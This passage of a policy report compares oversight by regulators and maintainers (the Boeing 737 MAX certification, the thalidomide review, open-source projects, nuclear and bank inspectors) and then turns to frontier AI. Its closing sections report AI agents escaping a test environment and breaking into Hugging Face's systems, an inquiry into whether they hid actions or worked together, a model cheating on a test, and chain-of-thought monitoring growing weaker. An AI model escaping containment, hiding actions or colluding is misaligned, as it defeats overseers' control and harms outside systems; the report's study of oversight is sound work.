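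Melo and colleagues reviewed research published up to early 2025 and concluded that AI could help automate the modernisation of COBOL systems, but might also put the retention of knowledge at risk. The one set of agency results they mention comes from internal assessments by the General Services Administration, which reported faster processing and fewer administrative errors. Those results concern the government's wider use of AI, so they don't show how well AI translates COBOL. Models have also improved a great deal since early 2025.

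A bank or agency could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. For translation, it could publish how often the old and new programs disagreed in a side-by-side run, and how many faults appeared after the switch. To test whether a tool recovers purpose, it could take several hundred rules whose reasons are on record, hide the records, ask the tool why each rule exists, and count how often the tool was right, was wrong, or reported the reason as unknown. Where the records are sparse, someone who remembers the rules would have to mark the answers, so the test is best run before those people retire.

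## Can a regulator check what only the maker understands?

TSB's directors had to take the word of the company that built their new platform. Aviation regulators have a similar problem with every new airliner, because the manufacturer employs most of the people who understand it. They usually deal with this through delegated review, letting the manufacturer's own staff perform safety checks on their behalf.

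In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, software that few people at the FAA understood repeatedly pushed the nose down.

### Why regulators let makers check their own work

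US law allows the FAA to delegate examinations and tests to qualified private individuals. At Boeing, these are employees called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they confirm that a design meets the rules. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them a pool of expertise, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review panel came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions.

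A regulator that did every check itself would need specialists in engines, software, metal fatigue and many other fields, and would have to compete with manufacturers for the same small pool of people. Some regulators place resident inspectors at the sites they oversee, and AI companies have begun to admit outside auditors, but both learn much of what they know from the firms' own staff.

Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 63 people in the unit. Only six of the engineers were senior. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of them were new to the work.

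These ratios look worse than they are, because the 1,500 were supposed to do most of the checking while the 45 supervised them. The panel thought extensive delegation was not dangerous in itself if the regulator stayed involved. But the FAA office also had to check whatever it had not delegated, so the same few engineers had to both supervise and do their own checking.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail.

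MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down in ordinary flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved badly at low speed near a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The panel's chair said MCAS had changed from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

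If MCAS went wrong, Boeing expected the pilots to correct it. It assumed that they would need one second to recognise the fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. At the same rate, a ten-second delay would allow 2.7 degrees. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result "catastrophic".

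MCAS could also start again after the pilots had corrected it. On Lion Air flight 610, the first to crash, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft had had the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser. The next crew did not know about this remedy because the captain had not mentioned it in the maintenance log. Boeing had removed MCAS from the manual, so neither crew could have read about it there.

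### What the FAA's engineers knew

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to speed trim, a function the 737 already had. They noted in their minutes that presenting it as new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and House investigators found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

The description mattered because of how the FAA chose what to examine. Boeing had applied for the MAX as a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The FAA's Changed Product Rule requires a fresh assessment only of the parts that change and the parts those changes affect. Because the angle sensor had not changed, the rule did not require anyone to examine what would happen if the sensor gave MCAS a false reading. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports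 that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found another weakness, which was that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not list MCAS as one.

The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review. Late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). The documents the FAA received would have been hard to use anyway, because Boeing had mostly revised papers written for the previous 737 and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, while the assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal files. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise its official test flights, too late to influence the design. The preliminary safety assessment still left out MCAS's low-speed role.

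Within hours of approving the redesign of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. House investigators could not determine whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

The FAA's test pilots, who flew the MAX that summer, knew about the low-speed role, but the engineers responsible for certification did not, Courthouse News reported. Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. Nobody at the FAA seems to have combined what the different staff knew.

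The certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the Lion Air crash. They questioned Boeing in January 2019 and concluded in a draft report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

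### Too little expertise or too little independence?

One explanation for the failure is that the FAA lacked the expertise to check Boeing's work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some of the FAA's engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the MAX, and that the agency had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. These specialists were particularly important because the safety of MCAS depended on how quickly surprised pilots would react. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, the agency would probably have demanded a closer analysis, and that its involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

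Staff numbers alone can't explain what happened with MCAS. Two engineers working 1,700 hours a year would have had about 16,000 hours between Boeing's application in June 2012 and the certificate in March 2017. If a thorough review of MCAS took 500 hours, which is only a guess, it would have used about 3 per cent of that time. The FAA could not have examined everything so closely, but it could have examined MCAS if it had known that MCAS deserved the attention. It relied on Boeing to tell it what deserved attention, as well as to do the checks.

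The other explanation is that the people doing the checks were not independent enough and commercial pressure discouraged them from objecting. Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators for the MAX. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room to mark the programme's milestones.

Some of Boeing's authorised representatives had already seen the dangers. In 2015 one of them asked whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. In 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two main factors in the crashes, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Four representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second response, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. This knowledge was withheld,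 in the sense used for Apple's unexplained changes to libxml2. Having more engineers would not by itself have given it to the FAA, although good ones might have asked for it.

Boeing's procedures made it harder for representatives to raise concerns with the FAA. They had to try to resolve a concern inside the company first, and then submit a summary of any conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave to the House committee, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

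This evidence has limits. Democratic staff wrote the House report, the survey figures cover only people who replied, and the committee accepted that staying silent broke no rule in some cases. The investigations also differ on how far the pressure affected the MAX. The Inspector General's first report, in 2020, described undue pressure within Boeing's unit but connected none of the cases directly to the MAX. The international panel reported signs of pressure on people working on the plane.

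Independence was also a problem inside the FAA. In at least one case, concerning lightning protection on the Boeing 787, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, who understood the issue but lacked the authority to decide it.

Even so, a fully independent reviewer could have missed the most important error. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance for test flights, in which pilots know a fault is coming. The panel could find no studies to support it, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the event. Boeing and the FAA were using the same unsupported number, so a second reviewer who followed the guidance would have approved it. This is a common-cause failure, and a reviewer needed to know how pilots behave to avoid it. Even at Boeing, the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding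 it, according to the House committee.

The record supports the independence explanation somewhat better, because people whose job was to represent the FAA had identified the main dangers while there was still time to change the design. But their silence did far more damage because the FAA lacked expertise. A regulator that can follow the engineering is more likely to notice that something is missing from the documents, and would have had less reason to hand MCAS back to Boeing.

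A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the proper process and that the process was effective overall, according to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed in 2021 that they had followed the process, but blamed the process's limitations for the FAA's "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The Inspector General's reading is more convincing, because a process needs to change if two organisations can follow it correctly and both miss a danger like MCAS.

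### Why the thalidomide review succeeded

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only a handful of medical officers in 1960, yet it stopped thalidomide, a drug that dozens of other countries had allowed. Thalidomide was a popular sleeping pill that some doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea, and it turned out to cause severe birth defects. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. According to the historian Warsh (2018), the FDA considered the application routine and gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. The FDA recounts that Kelsey refused to approve the drug because the evidence was inadequate, and that she held firm under constant pressure from the company.

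WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes three reviewers, although the story is often told as one woman's stand. Kelsey worked with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. They belonged to separate departments, and Kelsey admitted they were "not much of a team". Together they judged the application incomplete in many respects.

Kelsey was unusually well prepared, with a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, her earlier research on malaria drugs had shown her that a mother and her unborn baby could react differently to the same drug. While editing for a medical journal, she had also learned which doctors kept putting their names to weak studies.

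The rules gave Kelsey time and authority. The FDA had 60 days to decide on an application, but if a reviewer told the company that the application was incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days restarted. Merrell had to provide evidence that the drug was safe, so Kelsey could withhold approval without proving that it was dangerous or knowing how it acted in the body.

The FAA's engineers could have used the same approach, because noticing that an explanation is inadequate takes much less expertise than redoing the analysis behind it. In early 2019 they concluded that an outsider could not understand MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. If someone with Kelsey's authority had reached that conclusion in 2016, they could have sent the assessment back as incomplete. The international panel similarly recommended that the FAA refuse to accept a function's description if it is scattered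 across several documents.

A few reviewers can therefore be enough if they have the right knowledge and can refuse approval. But the FDA's task was easier in one respect, because thalidomide was the whole subject of Merrell's application and the three reviewers could not overlook it. MCAS was one of many functions in an airliner, so a reviewer first had to learn that it mattered.

The thalidomide case is also a single success, famous because the outcome was so good, and it owed something to luck. The FDA gave Kelsey the application because she was new and it looked simple, not because of her knowledge of drugs in pregnancy. Another officer might well have approved it.

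### What changed after the crashes

The FAA (2022) identified three main faults in MCAS: it used a single sensor, it could repeat its commands, and it had too much power over the stabiliser. Boeing corrected all three before the MAX returned to service.

The FAA also had a Technical Advisory Board of safety, systems and flight-test experts check the redesign, and the board's work appears in the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). According to a guide from Union College, such boards look for new features whose failure could be catastrophic and ask whether the FAA's own specialists reviewed every major issue. The FAA set up another board for Boeing's 777X. These boards address the weakness that MCAS exposed, because their members can decide for themselves what looks new without having to accept the manufacturer's description.

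Boeing continued to influence the FAA's work after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the recertification of the MAX, the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An assumption about that reaction time had contributed to the crashes.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to strengthen its oversight. The FAA also began setting up an office to prevent undue pressure on engineers who act on its behalf. In his 2021 report, the Inspector General made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. The recommendations included new guidance on pilots' reaction times and a process for manufacturers to tell the FAA when a safety assessment changes. He also asked the FAA to examine the conflict of interest that arises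 when the same Boeing engineers finalise a design and then assess it for the regulator.

New rules have not made Boeing's representatives fully independent. AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight* describes a later expert panel's findings on the delegated unit, which by then had about 1,000 members. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management, but members still feared retaliation for speaking up and did not clearly understand their role.

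### Delegation to Boeing in 2026

The FAA approves a design once, but each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing used to issue these certificates itself. The FAA took over the task for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the second crash, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production faults.

*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Boeing and the FAA had taken weekly turns at the final checks since September 2025, and the FAA made the change because their findings were similar. Its administrator said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

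The similar findings are moderately good evidence that Boeing's staff can do these checks competently. But the two sides inspected different aircraft, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The test would have been stronger if both sides had examined the same aircraft without seeing each other's findings. It would also help to know how Boeing's staff behave when nobody is comparing results. In 2017 and 2018 Boeing knowingly delivered MAX aircraft on which a required alert, meant to warn pilots that the two angle sensors disagreed, did not work. At least one authorised representative knew and did not tell the FAA.

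Checks on finished aircraft could not have prevented the two crashes, because the fault in MCAS was part of the approved design. A more relevant reform is to the Changed Product Rule, which the Inspector General asked the FAA to update to deal properly with new technology in old models. His office still listed that recommendation as open in June 2026. In October the FAA cleared the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the aircraft, after extensive safety reviews and thousands of hours of test flights, according to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

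## Does adding people who understand the system fix the problem?

Xz had one tired maintainer, PHP had a few engine specialists, and the FAA office that supervised Boeing had six senior engineers. The obvious remedy in each case is to find more people who understand the system and give them time to work on it. Projects and regulators have tried this in several ways, but few have measured whether they caught more faults as a result, so much of the evidence is testimony.

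### Paying maintainers

Lack of money can end a project whose maintainer is able and willing to continue. David Steele maintained pgBackRest, a widely used tool for backing up PostgreSQL databases. According to heise online's *Money for AI instead of Open Source*, he archived the project after failing to find enough sponsorship or a job that would let him keep working on it. IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* cites a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers, in which six in ten called themselves unpaid hobbyists and over a third had considered quitting.

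The available money is spread very unevenly. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024 and the Apache Software Foundation, which also supports many widely used projects, took in $2.4 million.

Funding was not enough for the External Secrets Operator, which had sponsors but still ran short of active maintainers. It delivers passwords and keys to programs running on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers. Its users include banks, governments and military organisations, according to the sponsorship profile in Ecosyste.ms' *external-secrets*. In August 2025 its maintainers stopped publishing releases, including security patches. External Secrets' *external-secrets*, which thanks four sponsors, explains that a "very small core team" could not sustain development, support and releases.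 The maintainers would still review other people's changes, but would publish nothing until the project had at least five consistent, long-term maintainers.

The Stack reported that only one of the project's four maintainers could regularly work on it. One of the four, Gergely Brautigam, had a day job as a developer at another company. A donation helps someone in that position only if it is large enough to replace part of a salary and the employer agrees to shorter hours. In an interview with TFiR, Kat Cosgrove, who leads part of the Kubernetes release team, concluded that money alone does not sustain open source.

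The case doesn't quite support that. Ecosyste.ms lists two current and two past sponsors on GitHub but doesn't give amounts, and a sponsorship can be as small as one dollar. The project's experience shows that having sponsors is not enough, but it doesn't show what four decent salaries would have done.

Another approach is to pay people to maintain software professionally. Geomys, a company founded by the programmer Filippo Valsorda, keeps several maintainers on retainer for clients who depend on software written in the Go language. It also takes over security-related projects that have lost their maintainers. In *Maintainers of Last Resort*, Willison (2025) wrote that this appeared to be working really well, though this is an informed admirer's opinion rather than a measurement. The approach makes good use of scarce people because one expert in web security can look after several small security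 libraries. It would be harder to apply to software like PHP's engine, which takes years to learn.

Larger sums are now on offer. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, counts at least five industry initiatives announced within about two months in mid-2026. The initiatives responded to a surge in AI-generated security reports, which had increased the messages sent to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from about nine a month to 70. It is too early to tell whether the initiatives have made much difference.

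### Adding maintainers

The External Secrets notice attracted far more help than its sponsorship page had. About 350 people signed up within weeks, and by early September the project had two interim maintainers, The Stack reported. The maintainers also set up stages for newcomers, who start as members sorting issues and contributing to features, then become reviewers assessing proposed changes and designs, and only then can become maintainers. Releases stayed on hold while this got going but had resumed by May 2026, judging by a new version of the project's installation package listed in Last Week in Cloud Native.

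This looks like a success, though it depended on a threat that a project can't make every year. The publicity has also partly worn off. CNCF's *external-secrets*, a profile by the foundation that hosts the project, shows 32 per cent fewer contributors than a year earlier. The number of people who could explain a serious fault matters more, but there is no figure for it.

Extra maintainers also protect a project less than their number suggests. Suppose each of four maintainers has a one in four chance of becoming inactive in a given year. If they drop out independently, the chance of losing at least three of them in that year is

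4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 + 0.25⁴ ≈ 5 per cent.

Maintainers do not drop out independently. When one stops, the others inherit the work and the complaints, which makes them more likely to stop too. They may also all depend on the same employer or sponsor.

The xz attacker, known as Jia Tan, got in by becoming the second maintainer the project badly needed. The criteria for the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) badge scheme include a truck factor of at least 2 and the ability to continue within a week of losing any one person. Jia Tan's arrival would have counted as progress towards both. A contributor ladder like the one at External Secrets would not have kept Jia Tan out, because it tests for competence and persistence, which Jia Tan had shown for years.

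The projects that most need help are the least able to vet the people offering it, because vetting takes time from a maintainer who is already overloaded. This is a reason to recruit before the last maintainer is exhausted and to limit what any one maintainer can do alone.

### Requiring two people to approve a change

Under a two-person rule, someone else must approve each change before it goes into the official code. OpenSSF argues that review by several people can reveal flaws that are otherwise hard to find. The rule also spreads some understanding of the code, because at least one other person has to look at each part as it changes.

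The rule needs a second person who is competent and has time. In a project with one active maintainer, either all work stops or the maintainer gets a friend to approve changes without really reviewing them. Even with enough people, the rule reduces review capacity. The two reviewers in this report's opening example could handle four changes a week between them, but only two if both had to read every change.

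In the xz case, a rule for changes to the repository would not have covered the release archives, where the attacker had put the code that activated the backdoor. Requiring two people to build each release separately and get the same file would have been more useful.

### When several reviewers miss the same fault

Adding reviewers works very well on paper. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

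0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of faults are of a kind that none of the three would recognise, perhaps because they all trained in the same place or all ignore the same files. Each reviewer misses 12.5 per cent of the remaining faults. Individually they are exactly as good as before, since

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

But the share that all three miss is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20 per cent.

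Out of 1,000 faults, 202 escape instead of 27. This is common-cause failure, and recruiting more people of the same sort hardly reduces it:

| Reviewers | Faults all of them miss, if misses are independent | Faults all of them miss, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 20.0% |

A weaker reviewer with different habits can help much more. Suppose the fourth person misses half of all faults, including half of those the others can't see. This person is the weakest of the four, but the share of faults that all four miss falls from 20.2 to 10.1 per cent. Freund helped xz in roughly this way. He would probably have been a poor reviewer of compression code, but he measured running programs while the others read source files.

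The 20 per cent figure is made up, and real teams seldom know their own. They could estimate it by planting 100 harmless faults and having three reviewers search separately. If each reviewer misses about 30 faults and 20 of those are the same for all three, they share a blind spot, because independent reviewers would have only about three misses in common. The estimate will be too low if the person who planted the faults thinks like the reviewers.

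### Testing a handover

A new maintainer can read every document and still not understand the system, as happened with the second team on Naur's compiler. Zhu and colleagues propose testing a new team before anyone relies on it. The team has to find and combine the relevant expertise, explain what its knowledge covers, apply that knowledge, and identify the questions that remain open. If the test reveals a gap, the team gets more explanation and is tested again.

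In a software project, the departing maintainer might give the successor an old bug report with the solution removed. The successor finds the cause, chooses between possible repairs and prepares a test release while the maintainer watches silently. The choice of repair is the best test of the successor's understanding, because several repairs may work and only someone who understands the design can see which will cause trouble later.

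Having the successor do the work can also expose gaps that nobody knew about. If a new team had tried to make a batch of Fogbank while the original staff were still there, it might have found that the written process did not work, and the original staff could have helped look for the reason.

There is little evidence that tested handover works. Zhu and colleagues cite three existing products that transfer a customer's conversation from an AI agent to a person. The products pass on the history or a summary, but their documentation describes no test of whether the person understands it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's effectiveness is untested and that passing such a check does not prove comprehensive understanding. Naur's story gives the method some support, because the second team's proposals for the compiler were an accidental test of what its members had understood.

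### Making the system easier to understand

Engineers can also reduce how much anyone has to understand, for example by removing a connection between two programs, as systemd's developers did with xz. This is easy when few people use the connection, but most features have users who will object.

A less drastic option is to divide the system into parts. External Secrets connects to the password stores of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and many others, and its new plan separates work on these connections from work on the core. Someone who knows IBM's service can then look after that connection without learning the rest of the system. This should make recruiting easier, although the project has published no figures to show whether it does. Faults between the parts still need someone who knows the core.

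Standard designs let people reuse what they have learned. American nuclear plants differ from one another, so an inspector who moves to a new plant has to relearn much of the job. If the plants were identical, an inspector could transfer in weeks, but any mistake in the design would be in every plant.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear plants and has stationed inspectors at them since 1978. Before that, inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records, according to GAO's 1983 audit *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*.

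Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, and there are about 150 in all, the NRC reported in 2022. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and check that the plant has fixed known problems. They sometimes inspect at night or at weekends. Employees can bring them safety concerns. If the inspectors find something serious, they take it to the operators and the NRC, which can enforce its rules. Specialists from the regional offices support them.

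Daily presence gives inspectors access, time and, over the years, understanding. Some resident inspectors told GAO that after about two years, isolated faults they had noted early on began to form patterns that pointed to deeper problems. A visiting inspector would probably have missed these patterns. But even resident inspectors do not see everything. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the manual in force since July, states that inspections cover only small samples of a plant's activities, which inspectors choose by risk.

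Inspectors risk capture, meaning that they come to see things as the plant's managers do. They live in the same towns and talk to the same people every day. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees, and no resident inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years.

Rotation brings a fresh perspective, but it also loses the understanding that the departing inspector had built up. Resident inspectors told GAO that they needed one to two years to become comfortable at a plant. Under the NRC's original three-year limit, an inspector could spend between a third and two thirds of a posting learning. Under a seven-year limit, the share falls to between 14 and 29 per cent.

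The NRC lengthened the limit to five years in 1981 and later to seven, partly for reasons that had little to do with capture. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997), an NRC staff paper, describes a plan to suspend the five-year rule on a trial basis, which would also save $1.75 million. It also shows that few inspectors were in danger of staying too long. In November 1997 residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.36 years, and senior residents for 2.13. These averages include people partway through a posting, so complete postings were longer. Turnover was probably a bigger threat to oversight than familiarity, since 22 per cent of the inspectors had left the programme in the previous financial year, twice the share in 1994, and the NRC was sending out replacements before they had finished qualifying.

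There is little evidence that rotation prevents capture. Callan's paper judges that the five-year limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but it offers no measurements to support this. GAO noted that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem but had limited ways of testing for it. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without compulsory rotation and had identified no cases of lost objectivity. This is only mildly reassuring, because a captured inspector is by definition one who doesn't report problems. GAO advised against compulsory moves, which it feared would drive out experienced staff. It preferred changing each inspector's supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly, and sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time.

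The evidence that resident inspectors make plants safer is also mostly judgement. The NRC's staff concluded from a trial from 1974 to 1976 that resident inspectors used their time better, and most of the inspectors and plant staff in a later survey regarded the programme as an improvement. Neither the trial nor the survey compared accidents or missed faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over years, even though the plant had resident inspectors.

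The two-week exchanges would be an inexpensive way to compare rotation with longer postings. If the visitor and the usual resident inspected the same equipment separately, the NRC could count what each found and the other missed. It would be evidence for rotation if visitors regularly found serious problems that residents had stopped noticing, while residents finding far more would favor longer postings. The results would be useful now because the NRC is proposing a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

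### Resident examiners in large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. The examiners can read internal risk reports as they appear and question the staff who wrote them. The OCC usually moves the lead examiner to another bank after about five years.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on complex trades while the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2013 that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some of its regular reports, and that the OCC had failed to follow up on warning signs. Even on site, the examiners depended on the bank to tell them where to look, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

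Rotation every five years may also be too slow. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reviewed its own supervision in 2009, one employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because examiners need the bank's cooperation from their first day.

Banks provide some measured evidence on supervision, because regulators grade them and many of them fail. The economists Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied banks that state and federal examiners inspected in turn, on a fixed schedule. The federal examiners lowered the banks' ratings about twice as often. The same bank can therefore get a different rating depending on which agency examines it, which supports alternating between agencies more than it supports moving staff around within one.

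Kandrac and Schlusche, two economists at the Federal Reserve, studied what happens when experienced supervisors leave. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not move with it. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. This is good evidence that competent supervisors restrain the firms they watch, and that a regulator can lose expertise when it forces people to relocate. However, those supervisors did not work inside the institutions, so the study can't show what permanently stationing supervisors there would add.

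## Who understands a frontier AI system, and what could outside investigators find out?

When an examiner asks a bank why a trading unit lost money, someone there probably knows, even if nobody wants to answer. But even the developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them, may not yet be able to explain why a system behaved as it did. Developers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on the examples and tasks they set it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody decides what each number is for.

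### Secrets, scarce experts and missing explanations

Suppose a model cheats on a test and an outsider asks why. Part of the answer is in how the company trained the model, and companies usually keep those details private. Few people could understand the details if they saw them. Even they could not be certain why the training led to cheating, because nobody can fully trace a model's behaviour back to its causes. Disclosing the details or having more experts would each give the outsider only part of the answer.

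Companies withhold details even from the published findings of people they have invited in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an outside inquiry at OpenAI. The company removed some of the report's background on how it had trained and used the main model involved, citing intellectual property. Readers can't judge how much the missing background matters. Still, the company has a real interest in protecting its intellectual property, and a detailed account of the training could also help people who want to misuse a powerful model.

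Few people outside the companies can do this kind of work. METR, which evaluates AI models, is one of the few organisations the public might look to for reassurance. In an interview recorded in February 2025, *The most important graph in AI right now*, its head, Beth Barnes, wanted to dispel the idea that experts had the risks under control: "The experts are not on top of this." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment METR ran of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window for all four companies was one month.

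### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing knowledge by working out what a model's internal computations mean. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular ideas, strengthen or suppress them, and see how the model's behaviour changes. They can also trace some of the steps between a question and an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

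Findings like this explain particular behaviours, but they don't let anyone reliably predict what the whole model will do in a new situation. Researchers also can't yet use these methods to show that a model lacks a dangerous tendency, because when they find nothing, they may have searched for the wrong pattern.

People who investigate a model's behaviour often read its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts or answers. These notes are in more or less ordinary language, so they are much easier to read than the model's internal computations. But they may be incomplete or misleading, and they are becoming weaker evidence. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

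### Code that staff supervise but did not write

A frontier AI system also includes the software that trains the model, tests it, limits what it can access and alerts people when something goes wrong. This is ordinary code that people can in principle read and understand, but AI now writes much of it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

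The 88 per cent figure shows that people are still involved, but a person can steer or accept a change without understanding the code. Truck factors have become less reliable for the same reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but the same share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and the measure leaves out faults that nobody has noticed. If reviewers' hours stay the same, they also have half as much time for each change.

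Knowing the code less well matters because security often depends on how separate changes combine. In its technical report on the incident that METR investigated, OpenAI warns that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes add up over days or weeks, or when the person making a change lacks the security context. OpenAI was describing production systems in general, but the same would apply to the software that confines and monitors its models.

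### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. At the end of the month, OpenAI agreed to let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

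The agreement listed seven questions. They asked:

- which models took part,
- what instructions the agents had,
- what they did and in what order,
- how they reasoned,
- whether they hid their actions,
- whether they worked together,
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI added the last one. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

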